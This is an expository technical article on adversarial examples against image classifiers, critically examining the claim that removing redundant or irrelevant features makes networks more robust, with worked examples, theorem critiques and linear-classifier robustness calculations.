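# Defending neural networks against adversarial examples by removing redundant features

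## Adversarial examples and three meanings of redundancy

A neural network that classifies images takes the brightness of each pixel in each colour as input and computes a score for every class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the network's answer becomes wrong while the true class stays the same. Research groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio described the problem in 2013, and no one has fully solved it. One proposed defence is to remove whatever the classifier does not need, from its input or its internal components, so that an attacker has less to exploit.

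The formal definition, which follows Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, starts from a classifier f and an input x that f correctly assigns to class y. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y, d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and every value of x′ lies between 0 and 1.

Here d is a measure of distance and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The last condition keeps x′ a valid image, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The formula does not check that the true class stays the same, so ε must be small enough to ensure this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, which would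 fool any classifier.

The best-known example is from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, labelled "panda", and moved every value in it up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" (the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the two labels).

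Goodfellow and colleagues explain why so small a change matters by considering a weighted sum, the basic operation inside a network. Suppose the sum has n inputs and its weights have average size m. An attacker who moves each input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by ε·m·n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. With ε at 0.007 and m at 0.01, the total rises by more than 10, although no single value has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size changes the total far less, because its effects on the sum mostly cancel.

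### Budgets and the two accuracies

A budget is meaningful only when its norm is specified. The table compares two ways of altering an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total.

| Norm | What it measures | Every value changed by 8/255 | One value changed from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
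| L∞ | Largest change to any one value | 0.031 | 1 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the whole change | 1.74 | 1 |
| L1 | Sum of the sizes of all changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| L0 | Number of values changed | 3,072 | 1 |

The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. The faint change to every value is just within the L∞ budget, but its L2 norm is more than three times the L2 budget. The change to a single value exceeds both budgets, but is the smallest possible under L0. Protection under one norm therefore does not guarantee protection under another.

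Papers on defences normally report clean accuracy and robust accuracy, as Bunzel notes in *VanillaBench* (2026). Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% robust accuracy at the L∞ budget of 8/255. The leaderboard's top entry has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

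The attacker's knowledge also matters. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and the details of any defence. A black-box attacker sees at most the network's outputs, and may have to prepare adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope they also fool the target.

### How an attack finds its perturbation

Most white-box attacks, like training, use a loss and its gradient. The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight or input value changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss, while an attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to raise it.

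Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step, moving every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Their method was built for speed and does not look for the smallest perturbation that works, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, takes many smaller steps:

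1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Return any value that has left the budget or the valid range to the nearest permitted value, then go back to step 2.

In symbols, one round under an L∞ budget is

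x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ],

where L is the loss, ∇ its gradient with respect to the input, and Proj the correction in step 4. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel value of 100 may then end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and its gradient stays positive, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The gradient may also change sign along the way, since the other 3,071 values are moving at the same time. That is why many small steps usually do more damage than one large one. Under an L2 budget the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until it fits.

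Adversarial training turns this attack into a defence. For each batch of training images, PGD first finds perturbations that fool the network as it currently stands, and the training step then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. The attack is generated afresh each time because the network keeps changing. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum: find the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of

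max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ within the budget.

Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training it scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. It scored 86.0% on adversarial examples made using a separate, ordinarily trained copy of the network. Because the same network's accuracy varies this much with the attack, a robust accuracy is close to meaningless unless the attack is reported too.

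### Why robust accuracy needs a hostile test

Some defences score well only because they make gradients useless to standard attacks, without making the model harder to fool. This is called gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it to find an adversarial example. Adversarial examples still exist, since a slightly larger change can move a pixel to the next level. Gradient masking matters a good deal for input compression, because JPEG encoding also includes a rounding step.

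Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a simple way to attack networks that round their inputs. Their attack applies the rounding when it computes the network's output, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack, because a rounded image closely resembles the original. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

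Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs to look for in a published evaluation. One-step attacks should not beat iterative ones, black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, and an attack with an unlimited budget should succeed on every image. Something is wrong with the attack if random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or if a larger budget does not increase the number of successes.

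AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes much of the scope for weak tests by combining four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One network with 93.52% clean accuracy had 89.48% robust accuracy under the first PGD variant alone and 0.00% under the full set.

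AutoAttack is also limited by its fixed settings, since a designer can build a defence that its four attacks were not made to handle. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example, aimed at a defence that adds a dummy twin for every real class. Training steers altered pictures of cats towards "dummy cat", which the model then reports as "cat". An attack that only lowers the score for "cat" tends to move the picture into the dummy class, so the final answer stays right. DAWA lowers both scores together, and it cut the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52%.

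A defence can still fail after its designers have tested it with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) weakened all thirteen defences they took from major conferences, although almost all had come with adaptive tests. Many of those tests had reused an attack built for an earlier defence. By 2025, later work had shown more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *AutoAdvExBench*. Measured robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit, because it reflects only the attacks tried and a better attack can only lower it. RobustBench therefore lists the lowest known robust accuracy beside the one measured with AutoAttack. These are 7.40% and 18.50% for a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

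### What "redundant" can mean

In *One Bit Matters*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018) give the clearest statement of the advice to remove redundancy. They argue that attackers exploit input that the task does not need and that the network has not learned to suppress, so reducing redundancy should be a designer's highest priority. They recommend doing this through lossy compression of the input, and support their advice with a theorem that adversarial examples can exist only where features are redundant.

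However, the word covers several different things. One is an irrelevant feature, which carries no information about the label but can still influence the output. Wang and colleagues give the example of the top-left pixel of a photograph, which would not be expected to help identify an object in the middle of the frame. Ordinary training may leave a small weight on that pixel, which an attacker can use. Deleting the pixel removes one of the n terms in the sum ε·m·n and loses no information about the label. This is the most favourable case for removing features, provided that the pixel really is irrelevant. If the training photographs of ships tend to have blue corners, the corner does predict the label and may instead be a non-robust feature, which is useful on normal data but easy for a small perturbation to reverse.

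Suppose a classifier decides whether a boiler is overheating from two thermometers that read the same temperature. Each reading is a duplicate feature, because it repeats information about the label that the other already carries, but neither is irrelevant. Removing one thermometer would reduce clean accuracy very little, so a selection procedure that ranks inputs by what they add to accuracy would mark either one for removal. But the second thermometer may still protect the classifier from attack, depending on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can falsify only one reading (an L0 budget of 1), the classifier still has the other, unaltered reading. If the attacker can shift every reading a little (an L∞ budget), both can be moved together, and the second thermometer offers much less protection.

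Redundancy can also be in the network rather than in its input. An image classifier passes the picture through layers of filters, each of which produces one channel, a map of where some pattern appears. Two channels may respond to the same edge, or one may hardly respond to anything. Engineers often prune such channels, or single weights, to make a network smaller and faster. Pruning changes the function that the network computes from the pixels, but the attacker can still alter every pixel and has the same perturbation budget. The effect on robustness is hard to predict.

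Whether a weight is surplus also depends on the network's task. Mądry and colleagues started with a classifier of handwritten digits that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks could learn to classify ordinary digits accurately, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks could be trained against PGD successfully, apparently because separating whole neighbourhoods of images takes a more complicated boundary than separating only the images themselves. Adversarial training therefore needed some filters that had seemed unnecessary on clean digits.

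The advice to remove redundant features may therefore hold for the corner pixel but not for the thermometer or the filter. Even if cropping the borders of photographs raises robust accuracy, that does not show whether unplugging a sensor or pruning a network would help.

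## The claim that adversarial examples need redundant features

Two papers supply the theory behind the advice to remove redundant features. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, argued that a single unnecessary feature is enough to make a classifier vulnerable to attack. *One Bit Matters* (2018), whose first author is a different Wang, claimed to prove that adversarial examples cannot exist without redundancy. Neither result is true as stated, but a narrower version of each is.

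### One unnecessary feature

Wang, Gao and Qi use the term "oracle" for the person or system that decides the true label. For photographs, the oracle is a human annotator. For PDF malware, it can be a sandbox, a virtual machine that opens the file and records what the file does. Sandboxes are slow, so people also use learned classifiers. The paper splits both the classifier and the oracle into a feature extractor g, which turns the input into a list of features, and a simple decision rule c, which turns the features into a label. The classifier is f1(x) = c1(g1(x)) and the oracle is f2(x) = c2(g2(x)). In a deep network, g1 is everything before the last layer.

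The usual definition of an adversarial example measures the perturbation in pixels. Wang, Gao and Qi measure it in the oracle's features instead, as a distance d2(g2(x), g2(x′)). If an annotator pays no attention to a background pixel, a change to that pixel has length zero, however large it is in brightness. They call a classifier strong-robust if, for almost every pair of inputs,

P( f1(x) = f1(x′) | f2(x) = f2(x′), d2(g2(x), g2(x′)) < δ2 ) > 1 − η,

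where δ2 and η are small constants. In words, when two inputs are close for the oracle and have the same true label, the classifier almost always gives them the same label too.

The paper's main theorem assumes that the classifier is continuous almost everywhere, meaning that inputs with nearly equal features get the same label except on a set of probability zero. According to the theorem, such a classifier is strong-robust if and only if inputs that are close for the oracle are also close for the classifier. (The paper calls this a "finer topology", but its own definition of the term describes the reverse relation.) The corollary about unnecessary features is that a classifier with all the oracle's features and at least one more is not strong-robust, however accurate it may be, if both sets of features are real numbers and a norm measures distance in each.

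For example, suppose the oracle uses one feature, a, and classifies an input as positive when a is above zero. The classifier also uses a second feature, b, which tends to rise and fall with a in the training data, and it classifies an input as positive when a + 0.1b is above zero. It may never make a mistake on normal data. But if an input has a = 1 and b = 1, lowering b to −11 reduces the classifier's sum from 1.1 to −0.1 and flips its output. The oracle's distance between the two inputs is zero because a hasn't changed.

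Note that b predicts the label here. "Unnecessary" in this paper means that the oracle ignores the feature, which covers irrelevant features but also non-robust ones that help on normal data. Comparing the two feature sets gives four cases:

| Classifier's features, compared with the oracle's | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Some extra, some missing | No | No |
| Some extra, none missing | No | Yes |
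| Exactly the same | Yes | Yes |
| None extra, some missing | Yes | No |

The last row includes the classifier that gives every input the same label, which is perfectly robust and useless.

The proof assumes that inputs with distant features get different labels, but this does not follow from continuity, which guarantees only that inputs with close features get the same label. If the weight on b in the example is set to zero, the extractor still computes b, so the conditions of the corollary still hold, but the answer no longer depends on b and the classifier is strong-robust. The corollary is therefore true only of features that the decision rule uses. This matters for the advice because giving a feature zero weight protects the classifier as well as deleting the feature does.

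The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. In the example b had to move by 12, which a realistic budget might forbid, so a classifier can fail to be strong-robust and still have high robust accuracy at a stated ε. A companion corollary establishes that a classifier with the same features as the oracle is strong-robust whichever norms they use, but only for sufficiently small neighbourhoods. It guarantees nothing at a fixed budget, where the choice of norm does matter, so a classifier that uses exactly the right pixels may well fail at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

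The corollary fits best where the attacker isn't limited to small pixel changes. A spammer, for example, can add words in a font too small for a person to see. Wang, Gao and Qi also point to an earlier experiment in which an evolutionary search evaded two PDF-malware classifiers every time. Those classifiers used superficial features, such as whether the file had a long comment section, which an attacker can change freely as long as the file still works as malware.

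In the paper's experiments on image networks, the network was trained to produce similar internal features for an image and a randomly perturbed copy, but no features were removed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the one-step attack at 10/255 rose from 20.92% to 65.98%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 94%. This result cannot rule out gradient masking because the attack was not iterative.

### A Boolean example

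Wang and colleagues begin *One Bit Matters* with a much smaller classifier. It takes three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each 0 or 1, and must determine whether x1 equals x2. The third input does not affect the correct answer. They assume that the network works without x3, and try all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1 for the two weights, w1 and w2, that connect x3 to the rest of the network. They count any triple that the network misclassifies as an adversarial example.

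One concrete network of this kind (the thresholds are an illustration, not the paper's) has two hidden units:

- Unit A fires when x1 + x2 + w1·x3 > 1.5.
- Unit B fires when x1 + x2 − w2·x3 < 0.5.

The network answers "equal" if either unit fires. When x3 is 0, unit A detects the pair (1, 1) and unit B detects (0, 0), so every answer is right. If w1 = 1, w2 = 0 and x3 = 1, unit A fires whenever x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5, so the network wrongly answers "equal" for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The table gives the number of wrong answers among the four triples with x3 = 1.

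| | w2 = −1 | w2 = 0 | w2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 = −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| w1 = 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| w1 = 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Only the setting with both weights at zero leaves no adversarial examples, as Wang and colleagues also found. Their counts for the other eight settings are higher, at four or six, but this does not affect the conclusion. They cannot be counts of distinct triples, because a network that is right whenever x3 is 0 can fail on at most four triples.

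Training on all eight triples could teach the network to ignore x3. But each additional useless bit doubles the number of combinations, and twenty useless bits have more than a million combinations for every pair (x1, x2). Wang and colleagues conclude that no one can train an image classifier on every combination of its useless inputs, and that the designer should therefore suppress or remove those inputs.

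In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that, in one setting, ordinary training leaves weights on inputs that do not matter. Their training data have d values per input but lie in a linear subspace, so the data do not vary along ℓ of the d directions. Each training step changes the first-layer weights by a combination of training inputs. Since no input has any component along the unused directions, the weights there keep their random starting values throughout training.

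An attacker can use those leftover weights. If k of the m hidden units are active on an input, then with high probability the gradient of the output along the unused directions has length at least

√( kℓ / (2md) ).

With half the units active and 90% of directions unused, this is about 0.47, regardless of the number of pixels. An input with values of ordinary size has a length of about √d, so a comparatively small step can change the network's answer. Melamed and colleagues prove that such a step exists when the unused directions greatly outnumber the hidden units, and that it gets smaller as the share of unused directions grows. Real images nearly fit this setting. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the images still vary slightly along the others.

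This is good evidence for a limited form of the redundancy argument, in which the harmful features are directions in which the training data do not vary. It does not show that the designer has to remove any features, because Melamed and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, smaller starting weights or a sufficiently strong penalty on large weights during training also make the network less vulnerable.

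Adversarial examples can also come from sources other than unused directions. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) started from the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie outside the region that natural data occupy, where training does not constrain the network. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that this cannot be the full explanation, because earlier experiments found adversarial examples inside that region too. A filter that removed every unused direction would not remove those examples.

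### The redundancy theorem

To generalise from the Boolean network, Wang and colleagues turn to information theory. Let X be the input, Y the true label and T(X) the features that a network extracts. The entropy H(T(X)) is the average number of bits needed to record the features, and the mutual information I(T(X); Y) is the number of bits they provide about the label. The features are a sufficient statistic if they keep everything the input had to offer about the label:

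I(T(X); Y) = I(X; Y).

A minimal sufficient statistic, Tmin(X), is a sufficient one with the lowest possible entropy. Redundancy is the excess over that minimum:

R = H(T(X)) − H(Tmin(X)).

If all eight triples in the Boolean example are equally likely, recording the whole input takes three bits. The answer is a minimal sufficient statistic and takes one bit, so R is two bits. Dropping x3 reduces R to one bit. Reducing it to zero would require the network to discard x1 and x2 as well and keep only whether they match. When the input determines the label, as it nearly always does in image classification, a minimal sufficient statistic is equivalent to the label. With ten equally common classes, it takes about 3.3 bits.

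Theorem 1 concerns a classifier f(x) = g(T(x)), where T(X) is sufficient and g is any decision rule. According to the theorem, if f has adversarial examples, then T(X) is not minimal. Redundancy would thus be necessary for adversarial examples. The Boolean example shows that it would not be sufficient, because a network that reads x1 and x2 correctly and never receives x3 has one bit of redundancy but no adversarial examples.

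The proof is an attempt to construct a set of features, T′, with lower entropy than T. T′ agrees with T on benign inputs and assigns each adversarial input x′ the features of some benign input x. The classifier labels x and x′ differently, so T(x) and T(x′) must differ. T′ therefore merges feature values that are distinct under T, which lowers entropy. If T′ is still sufficient, T was not minimal.

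### A counterexample

The following check is original and does not come from the literature. Let X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label Y equal X. The network extracts one feature,

T(x) = 1 if x > 0.9, and 0 otherwise,

and answers +1 when the feature is 1 and −1 when it is 0. On the data it is always right. The label has one bit of entropy, so any sufficient statistic needs at least one bit, and T(X) has exactly one. It is minimal and R is zero. Yet moving x from 1 to 0.85 turns the feature to 0 and the answer to −1. The theorem rules this out, so it must be false.

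Two steps in the proof fail in this example. First, the proof assumes that adversarial inputs have positive probability. The input 0.85 never occurs in the data, so changing its feature value changes no probabilities and does not reduce the entropy. Second, the proof assumes that the merged features remain sufficient. The adversarial input has the feature value 0, which identifies the label −1. Merging 0 with 1 everywhere reduces the entropy from one bit to zero, but the features then carry no information about the label.

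The second problem gets worse with more classes. To ensure that entropy drops, the proof moves all adversarial inputs to the most common feature value, whatever their true class. Altered images of cats and ships would then have the same features, perhaps those of a truck.

The problem is general because the split between T and g is arbitrary. Any classifier that is always right on natural data can be treated entirely as T, with g as the identity function. The features are then the label itself, so they are minimal and sufficient. If the theorem were true, no classifier with perfect accuracy on natural data could have adversarial examples, but accuracy on natural data does not constrain the classifier's output at inputs like 0.85.

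Part of the theorem holds with the missing assumption added. Suppose that x and x′ both occur in the data with positive probability, that both certainly belong to class y, and that the classifier is right on x and wrong on x′. Their features must then differ even though their labels are the same, so a sufficient T cannot be minimal. This version is correct, but it applies to ordinary test errors, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that the data would almost never contain.

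Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved a more useful result. They define a nuisance n as a random variable that affects the input but is independent of the label, such as the position of an object in the frame. If z is a sufficient representation of x, and n reaches z only through x, then

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

When the features are a fixed function of the input and the input determines the label, the right-hand side equals R. Redundancy therefore limits how much information the features can contain about any nuisance, and when R is zero they contain none. This is an argument for training networks towards minimal representations.

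Achille and Soatto's bound covers random nuisances, but an attacker's perturbation is not a random nuisance. The attacker chooses it after seeing the image and often the network, and it usually depends on the true class. Mutual information is also an average over the data, so inputs of probability zero don't affect it. The feature in the counterexample satisfies the bound perfectly, with no information about any nuisance, but still fails at 0.85.

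Suppose instead that the training data are spread out, with positive inputs distributed uniformly from 0.8 to 1.2 and negative inputs mirroring them. A quarter of the positive inputs now fall below 0.9, and T misclassifies them. T is therefore no longer sufficient, and a sufficient network must have a threshold below 0.8. The classifier, which had no redundancy to begin with, then resists the change to 0.85 because it is right on a wider range of inputs.

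### The opposite theory

In *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, Xie, Yi and colleagues at the University of Iowa (2019) argue almost the reverse of *One Bit Matters*. They agree that images are full of redundant and irrelevant information and that a good classifier discards most of it. But they think discarding it makes classifiers fragile, because an attacker then has to alter only the few numbers that remain.

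They work this out for a random linear compression from N values to M. Let x be an input and c the nearest clean example of another class, and suppose that the classifier tolerates noise up to a radius r around clean examples. To pass for c in the original space, the attacker has to cover the whole distance ‖c − x‖, less r. After compression only the part of the difference that survives matters, and with high probability a perturbation of about

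√(M/N) · ‖c − x‖ − r

is enough. Going from the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to ten numbers would give a factor of √(10/784), or about 0.11. Random noise does not gain the same advantage, because compression shrinks most of it too. This would explain how a classifier can cope with heavy noise and fail against a tiny attack.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing networks with the best possible classifier. In their simplest case, each of d random points in d dimensions has its own label. A classifier that picks the nearest point tolerates perturbations of a size proportional to √d. A network trained to output exactly 1 for the right label and 0 for the others can fail under a perturbation whose size doesn't grow with d, because it relies on a small part of what distinguishes each point.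 Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020), in *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, add that destroying information about the label becomes much harder when the classifier has several redundant copies of the signal.

These results do not really contradict the Boolean example, because the two concern different features. A classifier loses nothing by ignoring x3, which is irrelevant to the label. The Iowa networks discard evidence about the label, much like the reading from the second thermometer on the boiler. R counts a bit of x3 and a duplicate thermometer reading equally as excess, so minimising it would remove both.

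Xie and colleagues acknowledge that random linear compression may be a poor model of practical systems, and Gao and colleagues prove their results for structured, artificial data. Even so, their results make it hard to argue that less redundancy is always safer.

### What the 2018 measurements show

The theorem in *One Bit Matters* fails, but redundancy might still be associated with vulnerability in practice, and the paper also reports experiments. In one, Wang and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples are harder to memorise than clean images. They took a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, fixed a random selection of its weights at zero, and searched for the smallest number of remaining weights that could fit the training data to a chosen accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fitting clean images always took fewer weights than fitting adversarial ones.

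The authors read this as a sign that adversarial examples contain extra irrelevant bits. That is plausible, but almost any disturbance makes a set of clean digits less regular. The capacity test compared only clean and attacked images. Including images with random noise of the same size would have shown whether adversarial perturbations have a different effect.

In the experiment closest to the theorem, Wang and colleagues retrained convolutional networks with different proportions of adversarial examples to get networks of varying robustness. They then compressed the last layer's feature maps and estimated their entropy. The estimated entropy fell as accuracy on adversarial examples rose, for three attacks and on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

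The correlation is interesting, but adversarial training produced both changes. It may have made the networks robust in some other way and lowered the entropy as a side effect. To support the advice, an experiment would have to lower the entropy directly and test whether robustness increased. The measurements also included only successful adversarial examples, so each network's entropy came from a different set of images, with fewer images for more robust networks. An entropy estimate for a whole layer cannot show whether robust networks have fewer duplicate channels.

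Wang and colleagues also estimated the entropy of the inputs, hoping that higher entropy would reveal attacks. The table shows their simplest entropy estimate, in bits, and the average size of the CIFAR-10 images after compression. The DeepFool attack steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack searches for the smallest successful perturbation.

| Images | MNIST entropy | CIFAR-10 entropy | CIFAR-10 compressed size |
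|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.741 | 9.595 | 741.36 bytes |
| One-step attack | 2.488 | 9.937 | 872.40 bytes |
| DeepFool | 4.844 | 9.675 | 743.02 bytes |
| CW (L2) | between the two above | 9.621 | 741.56 bytes |

The differences are large on MNIST because most of a digit image is plain black background, so even a faint perturbation adds many new brightness levels. Photographs have no such blank areas. The CIFAR-10 estimates may also be close to their maximum. A value above 8 bits suggests that the estimator counted whole colours rather than single 8-bit values, and such an estimate cannot exceed 10 bits for an image of 1,024 pixels.

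The CW attack raised the average CIFAR-10 entropy by 0.026 bits, or about 0.3%, and the compressed size by a fifth of a byte. A detector has to judge one image at a time, and the difference between a photograph of a clear sky and one of a forest would be far larger than that. The paper gives averages without their spread and reports no detection or false-alarm rates. High entropy is also not specific to attacks, since Wang and colleagues found that ordinary random noise makes images more complex too.

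They also report higher entropy for attacked text. In film reviews, the average rose from 4.556 bits per character to between 4.632 and 4.701. But these figures come from comparing only the altered words with their originals, and a real detector would have no information about which words to check.

Other detectors have also failed when moved from digits to photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that kernel density estimation, which flags inputs whose internal features look unusual, was the most effective defence tested on MNIST but completely ineffective on CIFAR-10. An entropy filter would have a smaller margin on photographs than on digits, and an attacker who knew about the filter could look for perturbations that add even less entropy.

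## When fewer features help a linear classifier and when they hurt it

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and picks one of two classes by the sign of the total. It is far simpler than a neural network, but the worst attack on it has an exact formula, so one can calculate how much irrelevant and duplicate features help or hurt under each of the attacker's norms.

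### The safe radius

Let the score be w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b a constant. The true label y is +1 or −1. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right, so an attacker has to push it below zero. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and Hölder's inequality limits that change:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q · ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm applied to the weights is called the dual of the attacker's norm. For an L∞ budget the dual is the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the weights. For an L1 budget it is the L∞ norm, the size of the largest weight. The L2 norm is its own dual. An attack of size ε therefore lowers the margin by at most ε‖w‖q, and the answer cannot change while ε is below the safe radius:

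r = margin / ‖w‖q.

An attacker can reach this limit, and *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) gives the perturbations that do so. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker moves every feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight, as in the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Under an L2 budget, the attacker moves each feature in proportion to its weight. Under an L1 budget, the attacker uses the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. If features have a valid range, as pixels do, the attacker may fall short of the limit, so the true radius can be larger than the formula gives but not smaller.

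### Three classifiers with the same margin

Suppose a useful feature is 1 on some input and any irrelevant features are 0. The three classifiers below all have a margin of 1 on this input.

| Classifier | Weights | Safe radius in L∞ | In L2 | In L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the useful feature alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 100 exact copies of it | 0.01 each | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| C: the useful feature and 99 irrelevant ones | 1, then 0.05 each | 0.168 | 0.895 | 1 |

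In C, each of the 99 irrelevant features has only a twentieth of the useful feature's weight. Together they raise the L1 norm of the weights from 1 to 5.95, which removes five sixths of the safe radius in L∞. The L2 norm rises only to 1.117, and the largest weight stays at 1. Deleting the irrelevant features, or setting their weights to zero, turns C into A. *One Bit Matters* describes this case, and its advice is correct here.

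Turning B into A also removes 99 features, but it leaves the L∞ radius unchanged and reduces the L2 radius from 10 to 1 and the L1 radius from 100 to 1. Keeping k of the copies, with a weight of 1/k each, gives a radius of √k in L2 and k in L1. The duplicates therefore don't weaken the classifier against an attacker who changes every feature slightly, and they make it much more robust against one who concentrates on a few features.

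B has an advantage only if the attacker's budget stays the same as copies are added and the attacker has to alter the copies separately. If the copies are readings from 100 thermometers on one boiler pipe, an attacker can change them all at once by cooling the pipe, so the extra thermometers don't help.

The weights must also be reasonably even. Two exact copies of a feature with weights of 5 and −4 give the same output on normal data as one feature with a weight of 1, but the L1 norm of the weights is 9 and the safe radius in L∞ is only 0.11. Identical features receive identical gradients, so training from zero would not produce such weights, but training from random starting weights preserves any initial difference between the copies, much like the leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues studied. Deleting a copy and retraining would help in this case.

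Against an L0 attacker, B is safer only if the features have a limited range. If every value must lie between −1 and 1, the attacker has to reverse 50 of B's copies to bring the score to zero, but only one feature in A or C. Without that limit, one reading of −99 in B cancels the other 99. A classifier that used the median reading would be unaffected, but it would not be linear.

The formula also gives a test for deleting a single feature while leaving the other weights alone. Under an L∞ budget, deleting feature i increases the safe radius exactly when

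y · sign(wi) · xi < r.

The left-hand side measures how strongly the feature's value supports the correct answer. An irrelevant feature in C is at 0, below C's radius of 0.168, so deleting it helps. A copy in B is at 1, equal to B's radius, so deleting it makes no difference. A feature that supports the correct answer by only 0.1 would also be worth deleting from C, but it carries information about the label, so clean accuracy may suffer. The test applies to one input at a time, so the same feature can be worth keeping for some inputs and not for others.

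Under an L2 budget, deleting a feature with a small weight increases the radius only if the feature's share of the margin is less than about half its share of the total squared weight. Each copy in B accounts for 1% of the margin and 1% of the squared weight, so deleting one lowers the radius from 10 to 9.95.

### Spreading weight on purpose

Security researchers were training classifiers to spread weight across features before deep learning became common. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) trains linear classifiers to withstand the removal of features. For every training example, the method assumes that an opponent will set to zero the K features that contribute most to the margin, and it chooses the weights that minimise the resulting loss. A classifier that relies on one strong feature has a high loss when that feature is removed, so the method spreads the weight across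 more features.

A classifier trained to withstand worst-case feature deletions was compared with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier that seeks a large margin. In an artificial task with 20 features, one much more informative than the rest, the SVM's error rose as that feature was deleted more often, while the other classifier's error stayed roughly constant. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 50 training images per digit, the SVM's error rose faster than the other classifier's as up to 150 of the 784 pixels were deleted. Those pixels were chosen at random, however, so the digit results do not measure robustness to the worst-case deletions assumed in training.

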